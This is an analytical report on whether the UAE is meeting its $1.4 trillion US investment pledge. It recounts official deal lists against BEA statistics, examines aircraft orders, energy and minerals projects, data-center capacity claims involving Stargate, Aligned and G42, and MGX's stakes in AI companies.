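Neither government has published a running total, so a shortfall would be hard to spot. Emirati officials speak of hundreds of billions of dollars, but the deals on the embassy's public list account for at most $47 billion in Emirati money from March 2025 to June 2026, plus stakes whose prices the buyers did not disclose. American statistics imply that new Emirati direct investment in 2025 was at most about $20 billion.

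### The progress claims of 2026

Emirati officials grew more confident as the year went on. In February 2026, the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* reported 39 major deals between Emirati and American companies in 2025, "totaling hundreds of billions of dollars". Later that month, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba told executives and officials in Washington that the UAE was on track, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises* (2026). In March, after the war with Iran had begun, he wrote to the council that the country remained "open for business", according to Combs's *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge* (2026).

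On 5 June, Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Commerce Secretary Lutnick reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy did not publish the report or the targets, and it gave no investment total. It credited the investments with supporting hundreds of thousands of American jobs. On its promotional website, UAE Preferred, the embassy claims "well over 100,000 jobs" for trade and investment combined. The White House attributed 33,000 jobs to Emirati direct investment in 2023.

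Al Otaiba wrote to the council's members again on 19 October (*Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community*, 2026). By EconoTimes' paraphrase, he claimed that Emirati "spending and investment" in the United States, on energy, technology and companies, had reached hundreds of billions. He gave examples with sums attached but no breakdown of the total. One sum was for Equatys, a satellite venture to which the Emirati company Space42 and the American company Viasat could together contribute up to $1 billion once it exists. *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026), The National's report on the letter, stressed perseverance during the regional conflict and continued investment.

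"Ahead" means very little without the targets, and it is also unclear when the first year began. The White House announced the pledge in March 2025, UAE Preferred dates it to April, and the embassy's June statement refers to an economic framework agreed on 16 May.

A year after Trump's visit, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, published a lower figure. Its *Delivering on Promises* (2026) counts "more than $100 billion in investments, purchases, and deals" announced since the visit. Meeting the pledge at an even pace would require $140 billion a year. If the council's figure is roughly complete, either the first-year target was well below $140 billion or the progress report included deals that are not public.

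### $35 billion or $1 trillion?

The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In the July 2026 rule, BIS called the UAE a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion", according to the Federal Register. BIS gave no source or method for this figure, which is nearly 30 times the White House's.

The smaller figure is close to the official statistics. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures the value of all foreign direct investment at the end of each year. SelectUSA (2026), the department's program for attracting foreign investors, used BEA data to put the Emirati total at $36.3 billion for 2023 and $35.3 billion for 2024. The slight difference for 2023 probably comes from BEA's yearly revisions. Net flows were small in both years. Emirati owners withdrew about $1.4 billion more than they put in during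 2023, and added a net $446 million in 2024.

BIS's $1 trillion figure cannot be right if it refers to direct investment. Eleven days after the rule took effect, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026) put total foreign direct investment in the United States at $5.86 trillion. Japan was the largest investor, with $827.1 billion. At $1 trillion, the UAE would be ahead of Japan and hold about a sixth of the total.

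But $35 billion is far too low as a measure of everything Emiratis own in the United States, for three reasons.

- **The 10% threshold.** BEA leaves out any stake below 10% of the votes. A fund could own $20 billion of shares in a large technology company and add nothing to the total.
- **Old prices.** BEA's country figures are at historical cost, which is roughly the value in the company's books. A stake that has grown fivefold since the purchase still appears at close to its original price.
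- **Investment through other people's funds.** An Emirati investor in an American private equity fund usually has no vote in the companies that the fund buys, so its share of them doesn't count.

SelectUSA's figures for the UAE count investment by the country of the ultimate owner, so an Abu Dhabi fund that buys an American company through a Dutch subsidiary should still count as Emirati. BEA publishes figures both by ultimate owner and by the country of the immediate foreign parent. The Netherlands ranks second by immediate parent, with $751.8 billion, but much lower by ultimate owner, because companies from elsewhere invest through it.

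The US Treasury collects separate data on foreign holdings of American shares and bonds, which cover many of the smaller stakes that BEA leaves out. But these data generally record the country of the first foreign holder, such as a fund in Luxembourg, rather than the country of the ultimate owner. The Center on Global Energy Policy's estimate of about $321 billion in mostly portfolio assets is therefore probably too low. Adding BEA's total to the Treasury's still leaves out some assets, such as shares held through another country and property that falls outside both surveys.

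ADIA and Mubadala together hold roughly $670 billion in the United States, based partly on Hamill-Stewart's figure for ADIA. That is much closer to $1 trillion. The remaining $330 billion could come from the state energy companies, Dubai's funds, private investors and the central bank's dollar reserves. Fitzgerald reported in November 2026 that the UAE itself was highlighting $1 trillion in American investments. BIS most likely took a rough total for all Emirati assets, at current market prices, and called it direct investment. BIS may instead have meant the $1.4 trillion pledge, which is also "over $1 trillion".

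The $1 trillion is more likely the total that Emiratis own in the United States, most of which was probably already there before March 2025. It is therefore very little help in working out how much they have added since the pledge.

### New direct investment in 2025

Another Bureau of Economic Analysis survey is more useful for that purpose because it measures what foreign investors spend each year to buy, start or expand American businesses. The total for all countries was $232.2 billion in 2025, according to the bureau's *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026). If the UAE had invested $140 billion this way, it would have accounted for 60% of that total.

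The UAE's new direct investment was at most 14% of what it would have to invest each year if the pledge were spread evenly over its term. The three largest investors were Japan with $50.5 billion, Germany with $26.7 billion and Canada with $23.5 billion, so the UAE invested no more than $23.5 billion. BEA's figures by region lower that maximum to $20.2 billion. Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, which BEA counts separately from the Middle East, spent $188.5 billion between them. Subtracting that and Canada's spending from the total leaves $20.2 billion for the UAE and every other country in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America.

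Emirati investors could still have made large investments that this ceiling doesn't cover, because the survey excludes stakes below 10%, such as most investments in AI companies, and ordinary purchases of shares and bonds. The headline total includes only the first year's spending on multi-year projects. BEA's figures are preliminary and cover all of 2025, including almost three months before the pledge. But the official claims emphasize factories, energy and infrastructure, and spending on these should eventually appear in the survey.

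### Aircraft orders and projects in the UAE

Official lists of Emirati investment include a lot of trade, most clearly aircraft orders. Etihad Airways ordered 28 Boeing planes for $14.5 billion, Emirates ordered 65 for $38 billion and Flydubai ordered 75 for $13 billion, a total of $65.5 billion. The White House described Etihad's order as a commitment "to invest in" American-made aircraft.

When a foreign airline buys a Boeing plane, statisticians record the sale as an American export. The sale benefits the United States by bringing Boeing revenue and its workers jobs, but it isn't an investment, because the airline doesn't end up owning something in the country, such as a company, a building or a bond, from which it expects a return. Most of the payment may also be years away, since Etihad's deliveries begin in 2028 and airlines usually pay most of the price on delivery.

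Counting these orders toward an investment pledge is especially misleading because imports use money that a country could otherwise invest abroad. If the UAE spends an extra $10 billion on aircraft, its current account surplus shrinks by $10 billion unless it earns more elsewhere or cuts other imports.

The White House did not mention purchases when it announced the pledge, but some later descriptions do. Semafor (2026) called it a framework "for investments and procurement in the US", and the Business Council described deploying it "in purchases from the United States" as well as in investments. Counting purchases would make the pledge much easier to meet. American goods exports to the UAE were $31.4 billion in 2025. If all these exports counted, ten years at that level would cover $314 billion, or 22% of the pledge. Most of that trade would have happened anyway, since exports were already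 about $27 billion in 2024.

Purchases may also make up most of the council's $100 billion. Its list includes the three aircraft orders and five arms sales that the US government approved in 2026, worth $8.6 billion. If the total includes all of these purchases, they account for about three-quarters of the first $100 billion.

Other listed projects are in the UAE. The largest deal by value in the White House's $200 billion fact sheet of May 2025 was a $60 billion partnership between ADNOC and three American companies, ExxonMobil, Occidental Petroleum and EOG Resources, to produce more oil and gas. The White House did not specify where, but the Business Council places the production in the UAE, which would make the American companies' spending American investment abroad and ADNOC's spending domestic. The fact sheet's $181 billion figure for a cloud computing program involving Amazon is a forecast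 of what the program will contribute to the UAE's digital economy by 2033.

Apart from the cloud forecast, the White House gave sums for only three deals on that list, totaling $78.5 billion: Etihad's order, the ADNOC partnership and a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma. Only the smelter, about 5% of that total, was an Emirati investment in the United States. The White House said these were just a few of the deals, so the rest of the $200 billion may have included more Emirati investment in the country.

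### A recount of the embassy's list

The embassy keeps a public list of deals on UAE Preferred, which makes a rough recount possible. The latest entries in UAE Preferred's *An Investment Partnership Accelerating Every Year* are from June 2026. Those from March 2025 onward with a stated value add up to about $168 billion. Etihad's order brings the total to $182 billion. (The embassy dates that order to January 2025, although the White House announced it in May.)

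Much of this is not Emirati money going into the United States:

| Adjustment | Amount removed | Total left |
|---|---|---|
| All deals with a stated value | None | $182 billion |
| Aircraft orders | $65.5 billion | $117 billion |
| A Texas data center campus with no Emirati investor named | $25 billion | $92 billion |
| Older spending by the chipmaker GlobalFoundries | $13 billion | $79 billion |
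| Partners' and lenders' shares of three large deals | $32 billion | $47 billion |

Vantage Data Centers, an American company, is building the Texas campus. The embassy also lists an investment by ADIA in Vantage, but that money was for expansion in Asia, including a site in Malaysia.

Mubadala is a major shareholder in GlobalFoundries, which makes chips in New York and Vermont. The embassy lists a $16 billion expansion by the company in June 2025. Another version of the embassy's list, UAE Preferred's *UAE Investment Footprint in the US*, says GlobalFoundries had invested more than $13 billion from 2017 to 2024 and then announced an additional $3 billion, which suggests that only the $3 billion was new.

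The recount's last adjustment replaces the full value of three deals with the most that Emirati investors are likely to pay. ADQ has half of its $25 billion venture with Energy Capital Partners, and Mubadala has an indirect minority stake in a $21.5 billion gas export plant in Louisiana. For Mubadala's $6.2 billion purchase of the advertising company Clear Channel Outdoor with an American partner, the buyers committed about $3 billion of their own capital.

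The remaining $47 billion is still a high estimate. It includes ADQ's full $12.5 billion, which the fund may not have spent, and all $4 billion for the smelter. It also includes $10 billion that Mubadala committed to TWG Global, an American holding company with interests in sports. The embassy's headline calls that transaction a "$12.5B Two-Way Deal", so some money probably went the other way.

The embassy says its recount excludes "hundreds of confidential or undisclosed transactions" and that the true figure is significantly higher. It lists MGX's stakes in AI companies and its share of the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers without giving prices. It omits ADIA's everyday purchases of shares and bonds, which could easily exceed everything on the list. On the other hand, the embassy does not subtract sales, such as the roughly $15 billion of American financial assets that Emirati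 investors sold early in the war.

At an even pace, the UAE would have invested about $175 billion in the fifteen months from late March 2025 to late June 2026. By the embassy's count, it is slightly ahead of that pace. Emirati money in deals with a stated value comes to only about a quarter of that amount, so undisclosed investments would have to supply the other $128 billion for the UAE to be on pace. Nobody outside the two governments knows how investments were counted in Lutnick and Al Mubarak's progress report, but the embassy's method would support a claim of being ahead.

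### Energy, metals and minerals

The main projects outside data centers and AI companies are easier to follow, because most have a named site or a named partner.

| Project | Announced sum | Emirati share | First announced | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma aluminum smelter | $4 billion | Less than the full sum, since Century Aluminum is a partner | March 2025, without a sum | Planning (June 2026) |
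| Rio Grande LNG, Texas | No price for XRG's stakes | 11.7% of the first phase, plus a later 7.6% stake | May 2024 | First purchase complete; second announced in January 2026 |
| Commonwealth LNG, Louisiana | $21.5 billion | At most about $5.2 billion | August 2025 | Owners decided to build in May 2026 |
| Traverse Midstream, gas pipelines | $2.25 billion | The full price | April 2026 | Purchase agreed |
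| ADQ and Energy Capital Partners, power plants | $25 billion | Half, or $12.5 billion | March 2025 | No plant named on the official lists |
| Orion mining ventures | $1.2 billion over four years, and a separate $1.8 billion | Shared with Orion and, in the second venture, a US agency | March 2025 | Partnerships formed, no American mine named |

LNG is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The Emirati investments in the table total roughly $27 billion, or about 2% of the pledge, counting the highest plausible Emirati share of each project and excluding XRG's undisclosed payments. The investors may never spend much of that, and if they do, it will be over several years of construction.

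Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA) plans to build a smelter with Century Aluminum, an American producer, that would make 600,000 tonnes a year. Official descriptions of its progress conflict. The embassy's list of deals has EGA down as having "invested $4 billion" in it in March 2025. The Business Council wrote in May 2026 that EGA "is building" it, but the embassy wrote in June 2026 that EGA "is advancing plans to build" it. The last description is the most believable, because the embassy had good reason to report construction if it had started. EGA is further along with a smaller American project, a $71 million expansion of its recycling plant in Minnesota. The plant is due to reach 200,000 tonnes a year by 2027.

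**Gas.** XRG's decision to buy 11.7% of Rio Grande LNG dates from 2024, but it completed the purchase after Trump's visit in May 2025. The money may have moved after the pledge, but the pledge did not cause the decision. The further 7.6% stake of January 2026 is more likely to be new investment. XRG has also announced plans to invest tens of billions of dollars in American gas, from production to export, though the Business Council gives no breakdown by project.

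Mubadala's energy company has gone further with Commonwealth LNG. It owns 24.1% of Caturus, the American gas company behind the plant. In May 2026 the project reached its final investment decision, the point at which owners commit to building. The embassy lists the project's full cost of $21.5 billion, but Mubadala's share is about $5.2 billion if Caturus owns the whole plant, and less if lenders finance part of the cost.

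ePointZero, an Emirati energy company, is buying Traverse Midstream Partners, which holds stakes in major American gas pipelines. This is foreign direct investment in the ordinary sense, since an Emirati company will own an American one. But the $2.25 billion goes to the previous owners, and the pipelines already exist.

The UAE's long-term energy goal is much larger. According to the Business Council, XRG is supporting plans to raise the UAE's American energy investments from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035. The increase would cover a quarter of the pledge. But $85 billion is more than twice the Emirati direct investment that BEA recorded across all industries at the end of 2024. Market prices could explain part of the difference, but more likely the larger figure includes the full cost of projects in which Emirati companies own only a share, as the embassy's list does.

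The White House described ADQ's $25 billion venture with Energy Capital Partners as covering energy infrastructure and data centers, while the embassy describes all of it as power generation for data centers and manufacturing. Neither has published a breakdown of the spending.

There is little sign of progress on the ADQ power venture. The Business Council's May 2026 list covers deals the two sides had "announced or advanced" since Trump's visit a year earlier. It includes the smelter and the Orion partnership, both from March 2025, but leaves out the ADQ venture, which is about six times as large as the smelter. The council may have missed it, but a new power plant would have been an obvious thing to mention, given American data centers' need for electricity.

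**Minerals.** The $1.2 billion partnership between ADQ and Orion Resource Partners is an Abu Dhabi company that plans to invest in mining businesses and secure long-term supplies of metals. The embassy's description doesn't limit it to American mines. ADQ and Orion also formed a $1.8 billion consortium with the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that mainly finances projects abroad. The consortium aims to strengthen American supplies of critical minerals through mining and refining. It could do that by paying for a mine in Africa or South America, which would help American manufacturers but wouldn't be an investment in the United States.

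## Has the UAE matched its data centers with American ones?

Whether the UAE has matched its data centers depends on which American capacity is counted. If every US data center with some link to Emirati money counts in full, the UAE has far more capacity in the United States than it will have on the Abu Dhabi campus at the end of 2026. The total is only about 20 megawatts if the count is limited to new capacity that an Emirati company is known to have invested in or signed a lease for since May 2025.

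### What is running in the UAE

In June 2026 the UAE Embassy expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to come online by the end of the year, but most of that will be late. Nagraj (2026) reported on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. Khazna is only starting to mobilize for the next phase.

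Even the 200 megawatts are a few months behind schedule. Khaldoon Al Mubarak had said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, The National (2025) reported. A G42 executive had expected about 300 megawatts at the campus that year, according to The National's (2025) report on the Aligned purchase.

The embassy gave no breakdown of its 500 megawatts. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) describes a separate 200-megawatt expansion for Microsoft through Khazna and a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is about to deliver in the emirate of Ajman. These and the two campus buildings total 500 megawatts, so officials may have added up Khazna's projects across the country. That is a guess, and a site in Ajman can't be part of a campus in Abu Dhabi.

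Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Six people told Reuters that the government was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country instead of a single campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

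If the campus becomes a network, the comparison should include all data centers in the UAE, as the White House's wording does. Chambers cites an estimate that they used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts. Adding the two campus buildings and Ajman gives at least 640 megawatts to match. The rest of this section counts only the campus, with 200 megawatts built and 500 promised, which gives the UAE less to match.

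### The US Stargate venture

MGX helped launch Stargate, OpenAI's program for building data centers. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced a company that would invest $100 billion at first and $500 billion in total, partly with borrowed money, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). TechSpot reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each hold 40%, and that MGX and Oracle had each committed $7 billion. If those four were the only owners, MGX would have about 10% of the equity. Its $7 billion would be 7% of the first $100 billion.

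That company seems never to have built anything. More than a year after the announcement, it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which cites The Information. OpenAI went back to separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank. There is no public sign that MGX ever paid in its full $7 billion.

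The name "Stargate" now covers much more than the original company. OpenAI executives told Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Wang that it includes data center projects that began months before the January announcement. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank jointly announced five more American sites for the program (SoftBank, 2025). MGX did not join them in the announcement.

The flagship site is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company records, estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026, with 824 megawatts for computing equipment. Oracle had confirmed six of them, or 618 megawatts, in September. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the chips there have the computing power of about 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi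 will have about a quarter of that. Abilene is larger and more powerful, so it would satisfy both parts of the White House's wording.

But it is hard to find any Emirati money in the site. Crews began clearing the land in May 2024, almost ten months before the UAE made its pledge. Oracle owns the chips. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes press reports that JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion for the site and that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash. In 2025, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* described Oracle and OpenAI as building without SoftBank, when the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts.

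The other six American sites had no running capacity in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware at each of them. Vantage is building one of the six in Shackelford County, Texas. This site is probably the $25 billion Texas campus on the embassy's list of deals, but the embassy names no Emirati investor for that campus.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips. If so, the UAE has done little so far to meet that commitment. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, which uses Stargate's Abilene site, but that is a weak reason to count Abilene as a UAE investment. If it counted, the sites of the other AI companies MGX has invested in would count too, and the three largest of those in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* would give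 the UAE credit for about 2,800 megawatts.

### Aligned Data Centers

Aligned is the largest American data center business in which an Emirati investor clearly has a stake. MGX, the AI Infrastructure Partnership and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners completed their purchase of the company on 21 July 2026 (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). It was the AI Infrastructure Partnership's first investment. The price of about $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes debt, so the buyers will have paid less for the shares.

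None of the companies has published MGX's percentage stake, and it is hard to estimate. MGX bought in its own name and is also a founder of the partnership, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025). Kuwait's sovereign fund took part through its infrastructure arm, which Milbank advised on the deal (Milbank, 2026).

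MGX's share may not be all Emirati money either. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, and Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that much of the money came from outside investors. If MGX paid for Aligned through this fund, some of the megawatts credited to MGX belong to investors from other countries.

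Aligned's capacity is just as unclear. The company has 51 campuses and more than 6,400 megawatts of "operational and planned capacity", a figure that combines working data centers with ones that may not open for years. The total also includes sites in Brazil, Mexico and Chile, which can't count toward a promise about the United States.

A rough check against Aligned's $40 billion purchase price suggests that the company has more than 500 megawatts running. At the $11.9 million per megawatt used earlier for everything except chips, that sum would pay for about 3,400 megawatts of buildings and power equipment. The buyers were also paying for land, contracts and future growth, so the capacity in service must be well below that. But they would be unlikely to pay so much for a company with only a few hundred megawatts running.

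### ADQ's and G42's American sites

ADQ's venture with Energy Capital Partners has not yet added a data center to the count. The White House named none when it announced the venture, and none has appeared on the official lists since.

G42 made the boldest promise. In November 2025, a day after the Commerce Department approved its first chips, chief executive Peng Xiao said that G42 would "continue to match in the U.S." what it builds in the UAE, according to G42 (2025). Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips* quotes him as saying that everything G42 builds in the UAE will be "matched exactly" in the United States. G42's English release doesn't contain the word "exactly", so this is probably a loose translation. Even the release's milder wording, "continue to match", implies that G42 was already matching its Emirati sites.

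G42's known American sites are much smaller. In May 2026 its subsidiary Core42 became the main tenant of a Minneapolis office building that the owner is converting into a data center. Core42 took 20 megawatts there, a tenth of the capacity Khazna has just finished in Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) called the deal part of a "nascent push" into the American market.

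G42 also has supercomputers in the United States. From 2023 it worked with the American chip company Cerebras to install a network of them in Santa Clara and Stockton, California, then in Dallas and Minneapolis, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. In late 2025 it announced another in New York, Maximus-01, which ranked 20th in the world. G42 has not published how much power these machines use, but supercomputers of this size usually draw a few megawatts each, so they would do little to close a gap of 180 megawatts.

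Xiao's statement is therefore false if "we" means G42 alone. It is easier to defend if "we" includes G42's partners, because Oracle and OpenAI have built far more in Texas than G42 has in Abu Dhabi. But G42 would then be taking credit for data centers its partners were building anyway.

### Three ways to count

| Project | American capacity | Emirati share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW running | None documented; MGX was to own 7% to 10% of the original venture | New building, begun in May 2024 |
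| Six other Stargate sites | None running in April 2026; about 8,000 MW planned | None documented | New building |
| Aligned Data Centers | Undisclosed part of 6,400 MW running and planned | MGX's share undisclosed | Purchase |
| ADQ and Energy Capital Partners | None announced | Half of the venture | None identified |
| Core42, Minneapolis | 20 MW | Core42 is the tenant | Lease in a converted building |
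| G42's supercomputers | Not published | Partly with Cerebras | New machines, most from before May 2025 |

The first method counts the full capacity of any project with Emirati money, however little. If MGX's role in launching Stargate is enough to include Abilene, the total is 844 megawatts, more than the 500 promised for the campus, even before adding anything from Aligned. Without Abilene, the UAE would reach 500 only if Aligned has at least 480 megawatts running in the United States, which it probably does.

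This method is the closest to the White House's wording, but it produces odd results. For example, the count would not change if MGX sold most of its stake in Aligned.

The second method credits the UAE only with its share of each project. Core42's lease counts as 20 megawatts, and MGX's planned stake in Stargate would add 58 to 82 from Abilene if it applied there, which it probably doesn't. The rest depends on the two missing figures for Aligned. If MGX owns a fifth of the company and Abilene is excluded, Aligned would need 900 megawatts running in the United States for the UAE to match the 200 it has built, and 2,400 to match the promised 500. If MGX owns a third, Aligned would need 540 and 1,440.

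By this count, the UAE may well have matched the two finished buildings. It would have matched all 500 megawatts only if its stake in Aligned were very large or Aligned had already built a good part of its 6,400 megawatts.

The third method counts only new capacity. It excludes Aligned, which was a takeover, and Abilene, which is new but has no documented Emirati funding. That leaves the 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, assuming they are ready by the end of 2026.

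| Method | American megawatts | Matches the 200 MW built? | Matches the 500 MW promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity, with Abilene | 844, plus Aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Full capacity, without Abilene | 20, plus Aligned | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Emirati share only, without Abilene | 20, plus MGX's share of Aligned | Possibly | Doubtful |
| New capacity only | 20 | No | No |

An American site could be running now if an Emirati fund had started one when G42 started building in Abu Dhabi. The two buildings there took eighteen months from the first land clearing, and the first building in Abilene took about sixteen. The UAE can fairly object that the framework is only nineteen months old and has no published deadline.

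Anyone with access to Aligned's records could quickly settle most of this question. The missing figures are how many megawatts Aligned has running in the United States, what percentage of the company MGX owns, and how much of the money behind that stake is Emirati. A fourth figure, the amount MGX has actually paid into Stargate, would show whether the UAE deserves any credit for Abilene. The two governments could publish all four without revealing anything sensitive about chips or security.

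### Would the American sites exist without Emirati money?

Abilene almost certainly would. Its builders had land, lenders and a customer before the UAE promised anything.

Most of Aligned's running and planned capacity would exist without its new owners. When the Australian investment group Macquarie first bought into Aligned in 2018, it had two data centers and 85 megawatts, according to Macquarie (2026). By the time Macquarie agreed to sell, in October 2025, the running and planned total was more than 5,000 megawatts, Converge Digest reported. It passed 6,400 megawatts before the new owners took over. The new owners may have encouraged the last part of that growth, since everyone involved knew the sale was coming, but they did not yet control the company.

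The new owners' $5 billion for expansion is the most likely way for Emirati money to add capacity. At $11.9 million per megawatt, it would pay for about 420 megawatts of buildings and equipment, or more if Aligned also borrows. If MGX provides a fifth of the money, its share would pay for 84 megawatts. BTW Media points out that the owners have not said which projects will get the money or when these could open. Aligned also had other ways to raise it, since Macquarie and its partners had already put in more than $5 billion of new equity, according to Macquarie's *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*.

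On the other hand, an investor with tens of billions of dollars might well enable some data centers that would not otherwise be built. Data centers are so expensive that even rich companies struggle to pay for them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried to build its own but could not get the financing. MGX's money may also have helped indirectly. When it buys new shares in OpenAI, OpenAI can use the cash to rent computing capacity, and a developer can borrow against that rent. The $40 billion purchase also gave the sellers money they can invest in other data centers, though they can just as easily invest it in other infrastructure, such as toll roads.

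But money is only one of the limits on construction. Executives told Seetharaman and Wang in 2025 that supply bottlenecks and a shortage of chips were slowing it. Where that is true, an extra billion dollars from the UAE mostly changes who owns the next data center. It might even raise prices for everyone else trying to buy the same turbines and transformers.

Core42's Minneapolis lease is more likely to have added capacity, because a developer often needs a main tenant before it can finance a conversion. Given the demand, though, another company might have taken the space. G42's older supercomputers are perhaps the strongest example of added capacity, since G42 was Cerebras's partner in building that network and the machines might never have existed without it. But G42 began the work in 2023, almost two years before the UAE made its matching promise.

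## What does MGX own in US AI companies?

Abu Dhabi has also bought shares in US AI companies through MGX, which holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and SpaceX. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, in early 2026. MGX probably owns a little over 1% of Anthropic, and the sizes of its OpenAI and SpaceX stakes are unpublished. The only percentage on the public record is its 15% stake in TikTok's US joint venture.

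News reports often put MGX's name next to the total raised in a funding round, which makes its investments look much bigger than they are. Since the pledge, MGX has joined six rounds whose totals are given below: two each for Anthropic and the data company Databricks, and one each for OpenAI and xAI. The six rounds raised $243 billion from all investors, about five times the size of MGX's main fund.

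### Who owns and runs MGX

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a global AI race, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Media Office says the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology established the company in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners.

Mubadala and G42 are also MGX's owners. MGX files a disclosure form for investment managers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a profile that draws on the form, traces one chain of ownership from the Abu Dhabi government through Mubadala and another through G42. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own part of G42, so they probably have small indirect stakes in MGX.

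Sheikh Tahnoon and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who lead MGX's board, attended the 2025 meeting that endorsed new investments in OpenAI and Databricks, as did Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42. Xiao therefore has a say in whether MGX buys OpenAI shares while G42 builds the Abu Dhabi data center that OpenAI plans to use. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who runs MGX, previously headed Mubadala's direct investments, according to Semafor.

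MGX also manages money for outside investors. Its $49 billion first fund includes money from institutions and private investors "from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI, SpaceX and TikTok among the fund's holdings. As with Aligned, outside investors own part of what MGX holds, but a fund manager usually votes all of a fund's shares.

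MGX is too small to deliver much of the $1.4 trillion pledge. Semafor reported that it aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year, and UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) says it aims to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. Together, those targets imply up to $8 billion a year for the United States, or about 6% of the $140 billion a year needed to meet the pledge at an even pace. MGX may well have exceeded $10 billion in deals in 2026, but even investing 80% of the entire $49 billion fund in the United States would cover less than 3% of the pledge.

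### How MGX invests

MGX usually invests by joining a funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. It has "co-led" several rounds. A lead investor typically negotiates the terms and often puts in more than most of the others, but you can't tell from the title how much it invested. A round can also have many co-leads. MGX co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round with a group that included D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ.

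MGX has also bought OpenAI shares in what The National (2026) calls "large secondary transactions". In a secondary sale, the buyer pays an existing shareholder, such as an employee or early investor, so the company receives no money to spend on computing power.

MGX works with partners to acquire businesses. MGX and Silver Lake acquired 51% of the chipmaker Altera, and both are investors in the TikTok venture. MGX was also part of a larger group that bought Aligned Data Centers.

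MGX owns stakes in three competing AI developers, which could look like a conflict of interest. According to Semafor, MGX regards them as distinct businesses, with OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic among companies. A simpler explanation is that nobody knows which developer will do best, and MGX can afford to invest in all three.

### OpenAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, five months before the pledge. The round raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and MGX was "a significant investor" in it, according to Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*. TRENDS MENA also confirmed MGX's participation. Neither source gives the amount MGX invested.

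MGX made what the Media Office called "an additional major investment" in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. OpenAI announced the round on 31 March 2025, ten days after the White House announced the pledge. MGX may already have been discussing the purchase for some time, so the pledge is unlikely to have prompted it.

In 2026 MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. The state news agency called this MGX's "fifth follow-on" investment in the company, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). That makes six investments, including the first. Three were the funding rounds, and the rest may have been the secondary purchases.

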